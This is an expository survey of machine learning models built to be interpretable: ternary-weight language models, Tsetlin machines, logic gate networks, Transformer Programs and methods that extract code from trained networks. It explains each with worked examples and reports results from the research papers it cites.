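With such weights, a neuron doesn't need to multiply. Dade, Morri and colleagues explain in *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) that the neuron adds an input if the weight is 1, subtracts it if the weight is −1, and skips it if the weight is 0. Their software, developed at Mindbeam AI, ran BitNet b1.58 about 18 times faster than standard software on an Apple processor, and more than 90 times faster on some Intel and AMD processors. The standard software was easy to beat because it treated the weights as ordinary floating-point numbers.

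Activations in these models are still floating-point numbers. Dade and colleagues convert them to integers between −127 and 127 before each matrix multiplication and add up the products as 32-bit integers. Even in the worst case, a sum could include nearly 17 million inputs before overflowing, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. But the software converts the results back to 32-bit floats, and the order of addition can affect any later sums in that format.

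Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, describe how to convert an existing model. For each layer, they calculate s, the average size of its weights with the signs ignored. They divide every weight by s, cut off anything beyond −1 or 1, round to the nearest whole number, and multiply by s again:

rounded weight = s × round(clamp(w / s, −1, 1))

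A weight becomes 0 if its size is less than half the average size. The fire alarm's weights of 0.9, 0.7 and −1.3 have an average size of 0.97. Dividing by this gives 0.93, 0.72 and −1.34, which become 1, 1 and −1. These weights again give the alarm that sounds during a test.

A language model needs further training to recover from rounding errors. Malik and colleagues kept a full-precision copy of each weight, ran the model with the rounded weights, and used the errors it made to adjust the copy. Small adjustments add up until the copy crosses a rounding boundary and the rounded weight changes. The finished model depends on the rounding, and it produced gibberish when the researchers ran it with the full-precision copies instead.

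Their model, a conversion of Qwen3.5-0.8B with 752 million parameters, is only partly ternary. The table that represents each token as a list of numbers stays in BF16. It has 248,320 rows of 1,024 numbers, about a third of the parameters, and the model uses it again to score possible next tokens. The scale s is also a real number. The stored model averages 6.47 bits per parameter, compared with 1.58 for a purely ternary weight.

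The model lost much of its ability in the conversion. Malik and colleagues, who published the work through the company OneBit AI, tested the converted model on 29 benchmarks, and it clearly beat guessing on ten. On those ten, it achieved an average of 77.1% of the original model's accuracy. This figure overstates how much ability remained, because guessing also earns points. For example, accuracy at classifying text as positive or negative fell from 88.0% to 59.3%, which counts as keeping 67%. But guessing would get about half right, so the model kept only about a quarter of the original's advantage over guessing.

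Factual knowledge declined most. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find the answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge, in the activations of the model's last layer. The classifier got 43.76% right with the original model and 26.19% with the ternary one, and guessing would get 25%. The ternary model seems to have lost the information, or at least a simple classifier can't find it. The ternary model could still learn, however. After training on the positive-or-negative task, it reached 89.8%, close to the original's score after the same training.

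Rounding may not have caused all of this loss. Malik and colleagues attribute part of it to having only 72.4 million tokens for retraining, less than one fifty-thousandth of what BitNet b1.58 was trained on. Dade and colleagues describe BitNet b1.58, which had ternary weights from the start, as competitive with full-precision models of similar size.

Zhang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models*, argues on theoretical grounds that three values per weight are enough. The paper proves that networks with more than one bit per weight can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, although they may have to be extremely deep. With one bit, they can't approximate some functions, so Zhang calls 1.58 bits, the equivalent of three values, the limit. The one-bit result is for weights of 0 and 1, which can't subtract, and doesn't directly cover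 binarized networks with weights of −1 and 1.

These studies measured speed, accuracy and expressive power, not interpretability, and there is some reason to doubt that ternary models are easier to interpret. The weights in Malik and colleagues' model carry a measured 1.5821 bits of information each, almost the maximum possible, so the three values occur about equally often. About two thirds of the weights are therefore non-zero, compared with about 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest transformers, and a neuron with 1,024 inputs adds or subtracts nearly 700 of them. A ternary weight shows whether the neuron adds or subtracts an input, but so does the sign of a floating-point weight, and neither shows what the input represents. Researchers could test whether ternary models are easier to interpret by repeating Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's search for single-weight explanations on a ternary model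 and a full-precision model of equal ability.

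## Tsetlin machines and logic gate networks

Even when a network's weights are rounded to −1, 0 and 1, each neuron still adds up hundreds of inputs. Some researchers have replaced the neurons with logic. A Tsetlin machine learns clauses, which are lists of conditions joined by AND, and the clauses vote on the answer. Granmo (2018) introduced the design in *The Tsetlin Machine* and argued that people can interpret its formulas more easily than a neural network. A logic gate network learns a circuit of ANDs, ORs and similar operations. Once trained, both work with true-or-false values and counts.

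### A counter for every condition

The smallest part of a Tsetlin machine is a counter called a Tsetlin automaton, after M. L. Tsetlin, who developed it in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The counter holds a whole number from 1 to 2N, which determines whether a clause includes one particular condition. The clause includes the condition if the number is above N and leaves it out otherwise.

A reward moves the counter one step away from the middle, which makes its current decision harder to reverse. A penalty moves it one step towards the middle, or across it if the counter is already there. If N is 100 and the counter is at 180, the clause drops the condition only after 80 more penalties than rewards.

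A clause can require an input to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so it needs two counters per input. That makes six counters for the fire alarm's three inputs and 1,568 for an image with 784 black-or-white pixels.

### Training a clause by hand

Suppose x1 is smoke, x2 is heat and x3 is test mode, and we are training a clause that votes to sound the alarm. After each training example, the counters change depending on the correct answer and whether the clause matches the example.

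| Correct answer | Does the clause match? | Change to the counters |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true conditions go up 1 with probability (s − 1)/s, false ones go down 1 with probability 1/s |
| yes | no | all conditions go down 1 with probability 1/s |
| no | yes | false conditions go up 1 |
| no | no | none |

The first row makes the clause more like the example it matched. The second gradually removes conditions from a clause that is too narrow. The third corrects false alarms by adding conditions that the example fails, since one false condition stops the clause from matching. The user chooses s, and larger values produce longer clauses. For a clause that votes against the alarm, yes and no are swapped.

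We set s to 2, so each uncertain step has a 50% chance of happening. We set N to 3, so the clause includes a condition when that condition's counter reaches 4. All six counters start at 3, so the clause starts empty, and an empty clause matches every input during training.

| Example | x1 | x2 | x3 | NOT x1 | NOT x2 | NOT x3 | Clause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | empty |
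| Smoke only (yes) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | x1 AND NOT x2 |
| Smoke and heat (yes) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | x1 |
| Smoke during a test (no) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | x1 AND NOT x3 |

In the first example, x1, NOT x2 and NOT x3 are true. The coin tosses raise the counters for the first two, leave the third unchanged, and lower the counters for two of the three false conditions. The clause now wrongly requires no heat, and it fails to match the second example. Each counter then has an even chance of dropping, and we suppose that only the one for NOT x2 does.

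The clause "x1" wrongly matches the third example. This update uses no coin tosses, and the numbers for all three false conditions go up by 1. Two of them had dropped to 2 earlier, so they only reach 3 and stay out of the clause. NOT x3 reaches 4 and joins the clause, which becomes "smoke AND NOT test".

These coin tosses were convenient, and the clause could still change. Another example with smoke and heat might add x2 to it. Real machines use counters with more states, so a few unlucky examples can't undo the effect of many others.

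### From clauses to an answer

The clause we trained covers alarms caused by smoke. A second clause, "x2 AND NOT x3", covers heat. Two more clauses, "x3" and "NOT x1 AND NOT x2", vote against the alarm. The machine subtracts the votes against from the votes for, and answers yes if the result is zero or more. Smoke alone gives 1, so the alarm sounds, but smoke during a test gives −1, so it doesn't. These four clauses give the right answer for all eight inputs.

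Granmo first describes a version that joins the clauses with OR, then replaces OR with voting to handle noisy data better. He notes that voting can also make the patterns more compact. The clinic that refers patients with at least 8 of 15 symptoms needs 6,435 rules joined by OR, but only 30 single-condition clauses with voting. For each symptom, one clause votes for a referral if the symptom is present, and another votes against if it is absent. A patient with 8 symptoms scores 8 − 7 = 1 and is referred, while a patient with 7 scores 7 − 8 = −1 and is not.

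This works because the vote is a neuron with a weight of 1 or −1 for each clause. A Tsetlin machine is therefore a layer of logic with an integer neuron on top. If there are more than two possible answers, each has its own set of clauses, and the machine outputs the answer with the highest total.

The vote total also determines how much the machine learns from each example. The user sets a target, T. If the correct answer is yes and the current total is v, each clause updates its counters with probability (T − v)/2T. If T is 10, this probability is 50% when v is 0, 20% when v is 6, and zero when v is 10. Once enough clauses recognise a pattern, the others can learn different ones.

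### Clauses with integer weights

A machine with only equal votes has to learn the same clause several times to give it more influence. Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin (2020), in *Extending the Tsetlin Machine with Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability*, gave each clause a whole-number weight instead. The machine answers yes if

(total weight of matching clauses for yes) − (total weight of matching clauses for no) ≥ 0

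Suppose an input matches one clause for yes with weight 2 and one clause for no with weight 3. The result is 2 − 3 = −1, so the answer is no. Without weights, the result would be 0 and the answer would be yes. A weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of a clause, which is why the researchers consider integer weights easier to interpret than decimal ones. During training, a clause's weight goes up by 1 when its vote is correct and down by 1 when its vote is wrong, and a clause whose weight drops to 0 no longer affects the result.

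One test used records of 250 companies, each with six ratings such as credibility and competitiveness. With ten clauses, the machine learned a model that reduces to predicting bankruptcy if competitiveness is negative. This single rule was right for 98% of the training records and all of the test records. But some training runs failed to find a good model, and average accuracy over 50 runs was much lower.

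| Clauses | Average accuracy | Average number of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.4% | 8 |
| 10 | 81.4% | 45 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 148 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 379 |

A very short model was enough for this problem, but training was reliable only with many more clauses than the final rule needed. The ordinary Tsetlin machine performed best with 2,000 clauses and 3,622 conditions. Compared with that, integer weights cut the number of clauses by three quarters and the number of conditions by nine tenths.

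Across five small data sets, the integer-weighted machine used an average of 147 conditions, compared with 961 for the ordinary machine and 17,670 for one with decimal weights. A single data set accounts for much of each difference. The ordinary machine used 6.5 times as many conditions as the integer-weighted one, but only 3.3 times as many when the bankruptcy records are excluded. The decimal-weighted machine's average includes a model with 66,310 conditions, although a version with 4,406 scored almost as well.

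The researchers compared accuracy using the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. The integer-weighted machine averaged 0.777. The best of three small neural networks, which had five neurons in its hidden layer, averaged 0.770. The Explainable Boosting Machine, an interpretable model that adds up separately learned effects of the inputs, averaged 0.775.

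The Tsetlin machine's lead over that neural network depends on one data set, on breast cancer recurrence. There the Tsetlin machine had the higher F1 score, 0.511 against 0.458, but was right for only 60.4% of patients, compared with 71.9% for the network. About 70% of the patients had no recurrence, so always predicting "no recurrence" would have been more accurate than the Tsetlin machine.

### Training thousands of clauses at once

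Clauses are easy to evaluate in parallel because none depends on another's result. Training is harder to parallelize because the chance that a clause updates its counters depends on the vote total, so no clause can be updated until all of them have been evaluated.

*Massively Parallel and Asynchronous Tsetlin Machine Architecture Supporting Almost Constant-Time Scaling* (Abeyrathna, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2021) removed this wait by storing a vote total with each training example. Each clause runs in its own thread and works through the examples at its own pace. At each example, it reads the stored total, updates its counters if necessary, and corrects the total if its vote on that example has changed. For example, if the total is 4 and a clause for yes now matches, the total becomes 5. If the clause now matches other examples too, their totals stay out of date until it reaches them.

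The outdated totals did little harm to accuracy. Compared with a fast version for a single processor core, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on two classification tasks and rose on the other four. Training time on an NVIDIA V100 GPU stayed almost constant between 20 and 7,000 clauses. The GPU was 1.7 to 49 times faster than the single core on the classification tasks, and 156 and 212 times faster on two tasks that required predicting a number. These speedups partly reflect the difference in hardware, since they compare a whole GPU with one core.

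The researchers also listed results for neural networks, mostly taken from other papers.

| Task | Tsetlin machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 90.5% | 92.8% (DistilBERT) |
| Does "apple" mean the company or the fruit? | 95.1% | 99.0% (BERT) |
| Does "Java" mean the place or the programming language? | 97.5% | 99.6% (BERT) |
| Does a sentence describe cause and effect? | 92.6% | 90.7% (CNN-LSTM) |
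| Bike rentals, average error | 23.9 | 27.4 (simple network) |

BERT and DistilBERT are early language models that, unlike the Tsetlin machine, had already been trained on large amounts of other text. In the last two rows, the Tsetlin machine did better than the networks without this earlier training. These networks are older and much smaller than today's language models, and none of the tasks involves writing text.

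*torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026) describes software that trains on batches of examples. Suppose a batch gives one counter 20 chances to go up by one, each with probability 0.9. The software draws the total increase, perhaps 18, from the corresponding binomial distribution instead of simulating each chance separately. To find how many chances each counter gets, it multiplies a table showing which clauses get feedback on which examples by a table showing which conditions are true in each example. Much of the work of training logical clauses therefore becomes matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very well.

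The researchers compared their software with earlier Tsetlin libraries, but not with neural networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the new software took 0.79 seconds for one pass through the training data in batches of 100. The fastest earlier GPU library took 3.4 seconds, and a single processor core took 9.3 seconds. On film reviews, the new software took 1.9 seconds and the earlier GPU library took 21.2 seconds. The new software's accuracy on the digits was 97.5% with batches of 100 and 97.9% with batches of 32, compared with 98.0% to 98.2% for the earlier libraries.

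Larger batches can move the counters too far, because every example in a batch is compared with the clauses as they were before the batch. On one small image task, accuracy fell from 99.6% with batches of 50 to 92.5% with batches of 100 and 60.5% with batches of 500. Thambawita and colleagues recommend batches of 16 to 64. In their tests on digits, these sizes were the most accurate and took the least time to reach their best result.

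### Thousands of readable clauses

"Smoke AND NOT test" is easy to read, but machines for harder tasks have thousands of longer clauses. Gorji, Granmo and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Inference and Learning Speed of Tsetlin Machines with Clause Indexing*, report that a digit recogniser with 20,000 clauses averaged about 58 conditions per clause, or about 1.2 million conditions in total. Their film-review classifier averaged 116 conditions per clause.

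Gorji and colleagues sped up the Tsetlin machine by storing, for each condition, a list of the clauses that contain it. When a condition is false, the program can rule out all the clauses on its list at once. This made classification up to 15 times faster but roughly tripled the memory needed. The lists help a program find the clauses that decided an answer, but a person still has to make sense of those clauses.

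*Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues, 2023) shortens clauses by setting a limit on their number of conditions. Once a clause exceeds the limit, the first row of the training rules stops adding conditions to it, and the clause starts losing them. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of conditions per clause in brackets.

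| Task | No limit | Limit of 8 | Limit of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports articles by sport | 94.1% (44.1) | 99.1% (1.9) | 98.2% (3.4) |
| Questions by type | 85.8% (96.2) | 90.2% (1.1) | 90.6% (1.2) |
| Film reviews | 84.2% (27.0) | 82.0% (1.4) | 87.7% (4.1) |
| Photographs, two classes | 94.2% (60.4) | 91.2% (6.8) | 94.2% (34.1) |

On text, most of the conditions were unnecessary, and removing them often improved accuracy. The photographs needed longer clauses. With a limit of one condition per clause, accuracy on the photographs fell to 69.8%, yet the clauses still averaged about 31 conditions because the limit doesn't apply to the rule that corrects false alarms. That rule kept adding conditions, but no combination worked.

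Limiting the number of conditions per clause can also make some patterns impossible to learn. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. A clause for this has to check both switches, as in "x1 AND NOT x2", so clauses with one condition cannot capture the pattern.

The clauses for question types average barely more than one condition, so most only check whether one word is present or absent. If a hundred clauses for a class consist of the word "when", they have the same effect as giving that word a weight of 100. The machine is then close to a single neuron with an integer weight for each word. Such a model may be easy to read, but the logic does little to make it easier.

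Shortening the clauses also doesn't reduce their number. Abeyrathna and colleagues used 8,000 clauses for the 737 sports articles. Each clause is also only one vote, so a clause that is easy to understand may still have no effect on an answer because hundreds of others outvote it. Combining many decision trees causes the same problem.

Users of these machines often summarise the clauses instead of reading them. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (2025) says that large data sets typically produce hundreds or thousands of clauses, too many to inspect by hand. *A Comparison Between Tsetlin Machines and Deep Neural Networks* (2022) interprets a product recommendation system by counting how often each feature occurs in the clauses. For one class, the counts suggested that the clauses targeted young mothers buying things for their children. But counting features discards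 the information that distinguishes a clause from a list of weights, namely which conditions occur together.

Studies that test whether people understand Tsetlin clauses are hard to find. The 2020 study of integer weights measures interpretability by the number of conditions, and the 2023 study gives examples of short clauses and says people can understand them at a glance. A better test would be to give people a trained machine and ask them to predict its answers or find a deliberate error in it.

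### What true-or-false inputs lose

Tsetlin machines need true-or-false inputs, so other kinds of data have to be converted first. In images of handwritten digits, pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255. Thambawita and colleagues count every pixel above 75 as on, so 76 and 255 become the same input, while 75 and 76 become different ones.

Using several thresholds preserves more detail but makes the clauses harder to read. Gorji and colleagues tried up to four bits per pixel, which raises the number of inputs from 784 to 3,136 and gives each clause 6,272 counters. Thresholds on named measurements can be quite readable. The torchtsetlin software can print a condition as "worst_perimeter>=105.9" instead of "x37", which helps if the label is right.

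The labels in the bankruptcy study show how easily this can go wrong. Abeyrathna and colleagues numbered the ratings 0 for average, 1 for negative and 2 for positive, and turned each rating into three bits: "at most 0", "at most 1" and "at most 2". The third bit is always true, so it carries no information. The second is true for both average and negative ratings, but they call it "negative", so they read its opposite as "not negative" when it actually means "positive". Their final rule is still correct because it requires the second bit to be true and the first to be false, which happens only for a negative rating.

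Thresholds also make it hard to express arithmetic. One of the five data sets describes a balance scale with a weight on each side, and the machine has to predict which side goes down. By the law of the lever, this is the side where weight times distance from the centre is greater. A clause can only check combinations such as "left weight above 3 AND right distance at most 2". It can't multiply or compare two quantities, so the machine needs different clauses for different ranges of weight and distance. The integer-weighted machine's best F1 score was 0.954, with 100 clauses, while the three neural networks scored between 0.990 and 0.995. Someone reading the 100 clauses would also have to work out that together they approximate a comparison of two products.

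### Learning a circuit

A Tsetlin machine has one layer of clauses that can each use any input, whereas a logic gate network has several layers of gates that each take just two inputs from the layer before. According to *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Petersen and colleagues showed in papers from 2022 and 2024 that logic gate networks can learn to classify handwritten digits and small photographs.

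Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR (exactly one input is true) and "a AND NOT b". The fire alarm needs only two gates. The first computes "smoke OR heat", and the second computes "a AND NOT b", where a is the first gate's output and b is test mode.

Training usually makes small adjustments, which isn't possible when choosing between 16 separate gates. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains that Petersen's method avoids this problem by replacing each gate with a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1. AND becomes a × b, and OR can become a + b − a × b. Each position in the network starts as a mixture of all 16 gates, and training adjusts their shares.

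Suppose a position is 60% AND and 40% OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0. AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the output is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If a higher output would reduce the network's error, training increases the share of OR. After training, each position keeps only the gate with the largest share. If that is still AND, the output for these inputs drops from 0.4 to 0. The final circuit can therefore behave differently from the network in training, unless one gate dominates at each position.

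A logic gate network is thus numeric during training, with 16 adjustable shares at each position. Only the finished circuit is purely logical. A Tsetlin machine has logical clauses and whole-number counters from the start.

The finished circuit suits parallel hardware. A processor can pack one bit from each of 64 examples into a single 64-bit number and apply a gate to all of them with one or two instructions. Engineers can also build the gates directly into a chip. Kresse and colleagues say this could use much less energy than conventional networks, although they didn't measure the savings.

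### Proving that a circuit is fair

Kresse and colleagues trained networks on data about credit, income, law students and criminal defendants. To test a kind of fairness, they used the circuits to check whether changing only a person's gender or ethnicity could change a confident prediction.

In these networks, each possible answer has its own group of gates in the last layer, and the network chooses the answer whose group outputs the most 1s. Its confidence is that group's share of all the 1s. If 40 gates in the "grant the loan" group and 10 in the "refuse" group output 1, the network chooses "grant the loan" with 80% confidence.

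To check for fairness, the researchers wrote a logical formula describing two copies of the circuit that receive the same person's data, except for the sensitive attribute. The formula is true if the first copy's confidence is above a chosen level and the two copies give different answers. A SAT solver then searches for true-or-false values that make the formula true. If it proves that none exist, the network is fair in this sense for every possible person, including people unlike anyone in the data. The circuit uses no floating-point numbers, so rounding can't invalidate the proof.

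The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, or 150 to 900 gates in total. The solver answered each question about two example networks in less than 10 seconds, and one of these networks had 300 gates per layer, the largest size. The researchers also searched for the lowest confidence level at which each network was fair with respect to gender and ethnicity. The search succeeded within eight hours for all networks except those trained on German credit records with more than 100 gates per layer. A few hundred gates can therefore be too many for a complete proof within eight hours, even though each gate takes only two bits as input.

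### Why a circuit of logic can be unreadable

*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024) argues that the decisions of such networks are interpretable because we can extract logical rules from them. We can describe every gate exactly and trace any answer through the circuit. But knowing that gate 512 computes "gate 87 AND NOT gate 340" tells us little unless we know what those two gates detect.

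The network's wiring makes this harder. Each gate receives two randomly chosen inputs, and these connections stay fixed throughout training. A gate in an image network might combine a pixel in the top left corner with one near the bottom right. The network learns to use such combinations, which need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as a line or a curve.

Each further layer can double the number of inputs a gate depends on, so a gate can depend on eight inputs after three layers and 1,024 after ten. The full formula for a gate in a late layer can be very long, because many gates pass their results to several others, and the formula has to repeat a gate's expression each time its result is used.

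The same function can also have many circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counts 56 formulas, three levels deep, that all compute XOR. We can see which formula a logic gate network uses, but it may be roundabout, and then we would have to simplify it before recognising the function. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (2020), which translates trained neural networks into logic, treats finding a simple circuit as the key to interpreting them.

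A list of clauses and a circuit that compute the same function can also differ greatly in size. Suppose 20 switches control a light that is on when an odd number of them are up. A chain of 19 XOR gates can compute this, and each gate has a clear meaning, such as whether an odd number of the first seven switches are up. A list of clauses joined by OR would need 524,288 clauses with 20 conditions each. But if we build each XOR from four NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, the circuit has 76 simple, identical gates, most of which have no useful meaning on their own. Someone who saw only a shuffled list of their connections would have to work out that the gates form groups of four before discovering that the circuit checks for an odd number.

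## Transformers trained to be rewritten as programs

Tsetlin machines and logic gate networks replace the neuron with logic. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, instead kept the transformer's overall design and restricted each part so that software can print the trained network as Python code. The code and the network compute the same function, so a person can read the code while a GPU runs the network as matrix operations.

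### Variables in separate slots

An ordinary transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text. Each layer adds its results to that list, so the results of different layers overlap. In a Transformer Program, every result gets its own slot, which later layers can read but not overwrite. The first two slots hold the token and its position. Each slot holds one value from a fixed set, so it works like a variable in a program.

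One kind of attention head follows a rule that pairs each possible value at the current position with one value to match elsewhere. It copies from the nearest matching position, or from a start marker if there is no match. A second kind of head counts the matches. The neuron layers become lookup tables with two inputs. If each input has eight possible values, the table has 64 entries, and the code can list them all.

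As in logic gate networks, each choice starts as a mixture of options. During training, a setting called the temperature falls from 3 to 0.01, which pushes each mixture towards a single option. The software then keeps the most likely one. The program's last step still uses real-valued weights. Every variable adds one to the score of each possible answer, and the program outputs the answer with the highest total.

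### One program on one input

The simplest program in the paper takes a sequence of alternating letters and numbers that ends in a letter. It must output the number that followed that letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For the input b3c4a3c, the answer is 4. The program has two layers with one attention head each, and it got every test example right.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
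|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
| Copied by the first head | – | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

The first head copies the token from the previous position, using rules such as "at position 4, look at position 3". The second head takes the current letter, c, and looks for an earlier position where the first head copied a c. It finds position 4 and copies the token there, which is 4. If the input had ended in d, the second head would have found no match and fallen back on the start marker, and the answer would have been "unknown".

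In the printed code, one rule makes the first head attend from position 9 to position 0 instead of position 8. This looks like a bug, but the second head never uses what the first head copied there, because position 9 is the last one the program can handle and the second head only searches earlier positions.

### Accuracy and length

Friedman and colleagues tried seven harder tasks, with inputs of at most 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and 8 for the others. They measured the share of output tokens that were correct. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained new programs for the same tasks and also counted how often the whole answer was correct.

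| Task | Tokens correct (2023) | Whole answers correct (2026) | Lines of code (2023) | Lines after shortening (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.79% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.30% | 98.60% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.09% | 95.75% | 5,406 | 733 |
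| Count the tokens that occur equally often | 98.40% | 97.45% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 16.45% | 1,880 | 666 |

A programmer can reverse or sort a list in one line of Python. People have also written solutions using only a transformer's restricted operations, with two layers and one attention head. The best learned programs used three layers with eight heads each. A smaller sorting program, about 300 lines long, relied partly on rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads looks for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. If the head finds the digit, the program is more likely to output that digit at that position.

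Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the vocabulary size and the maximum length to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but the Transformer Programs got worse by more. In the hardest case, they scored more than 50 percentage points below the ordinary transformers.

On text tasks, the Transformer Program did about as well as a small ordinary transformer. Its F1 score for finding names in news articles was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for the ordinary transformer. Its accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative was 77.9%, compared with 77.2%. But a model that ignored word order scored 77.8% on the reviews, so they were a weak test.

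The programs for text are also harder to read than the one for letters and numbers. They describe each word by a few learned variables whose values are groups of words. One group contains Australia, France, Spain and England, which is easy to name. Another, which the code calls V03, contains "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". The program is more likely to label a word as a location if the word before it belongs to V03. This rule is exact, but a reader has to look up the group and guess what its members have in common.

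### Correct counts and wrong answers

One of Lee and colleagues' counting programs got every sampled test right but failed on seven copies of the number 4, where it output 6 instead of 7 at each position. The code showed that an attention head had correctly counted seven, but the list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had needed a 7. The researchers added examples with larger counts, trained five new models, and ran each one on all 335,922 possible inputs. None made a mistake, which proves that the five models are correct for inputs of up to seven numbers.

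The program for ranking by frequency was much harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have output 4, 3, 1, with the most frequent number first, but it output 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to the scores for the second place.

| | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except one count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Effect of that count | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

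The symbolic part of the program correctly counted the 4s in the input. The numeric part at the end then multiplied that count by learned weights that lowered the score for 3 too much, which produced a wrong answer.

This program has over 2,000 lines, with 96 attention heads and lookup tables. Lee and colleagues could trace individual answers, but they did not work out its complete method for ranking, even though the program is written in Python.

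### Solutions that training misses

Turning the mixtures into single choices loses some accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained a model to add numbers of one or two digits. At one point in training, while its choices were still mixtures, the model got 90.50% of the sums completely right, but the program extracted at that point got 14.16%. Training continued towards single choices, and the model ended at 56.12%. Better training examples and a larger model raised the best result to 76.30%.

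The outcome also depends on luck. On the task of counting tokens that occur equally often, all five runs with improved training data scored above 99.89% while the choices were still mixed, but only one finished with a perfect score, and the worst finished at 32%.

Friedman and colleagues looked at why training fails, using the task of reversing up to 16 tokens. They knew a correct program with two layers:

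1. Find the end marker and copy its position, which gives the length.
2. Subtract the current position from the length.
3. Copy the token at the resulting position.

A two-layer Transformer Program can represent this exactly, but when trained from random settings it got only about 24% of tokens right. The researchers then set the attention rules and the choice of which variables each part reads by hand, and trained the rest. Two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third 80.8%. When they left a single part of the attention settings random, accuracy fell to between 14% and 44% in three of the four cases they tried.

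A correct program can also be too large to be practical. Lee and colleagues wrote a program for ranking by frequency that uses a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the length of the input and V is the number of different tokens. The table has about 262,000 entries when N = 8 and V = 6, and about 18 quintillion when both are 16. They do not claim that this is the smallest solution.

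### From hidden states to formulas

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that instead trains a recurrent network without forcing its choices to be discrete, and looks for a program afterwards. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right, then looks for a pattern in its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the network carries forward as it reads.

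Suppose one number in the hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is 1.5 times an integer (1, 2, 4 or 5) plus 0.2. MIPS replaces the values with those integers. If the hidden states form clusters instead, it tries to represent them as bits. The network's calculation then becomes a table of integers or bits, and MIPS searches for a short formula that fits the table.

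For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits. It produced this program, where c and d are the current digits and b is the carry:

output = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts with the rightmost digits, 1 and 1, which give 0 and a carry of 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, together with the carry, again give 0 and a carry of 1. The last step outputs the carry, so the result is 100, or 4. Michaud and colleagues used a proof checker to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

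Converting a network to integers does not always make it readable. For a network that adds the last five numbers, MIPS at first produced code whose five variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, with updates such as "next a = −b + c + 190". Many different sets of weights give the same answers, and training had produced a messy one. After MIPS simplified the weights, it produced a readable program, also using only integers, whose variables stored the last five numbers and whose output was their sum.

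MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when asked to write a program from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the comparison is out of date. The researchers had dropped every task that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly, so in all 30 tasks that MIPS failed, it failed to translate a network that worked.

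MIPS found a program for addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, and one for checking whether the last three bits contain an odd number of 1s but not the last four. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states are slightly noisy, so a few entries in the table are wrong and no simple formula fits. In other tasks, such as finding the most common digit so far, the network stores information in continuous quantities that do not correspond to integers. The search can also become slow, because MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

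*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its Discrete Transformer has separate slots, like a Transformer Program, but each slot holds an ordinary number. Attention only copies numbers, and small two-input networks do the arithmetic. After training, software tests whether each attention head follows a simple pattern, such as copying the previous number, and searches for a formula that matches each small network.

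For deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, with x as the current bit and y as the previous one, the extracted code amounts to

v = 3.57 × (y − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

Few people would recognise the rule in this expression, but multiplying it out and allowing for rounding gives x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise.

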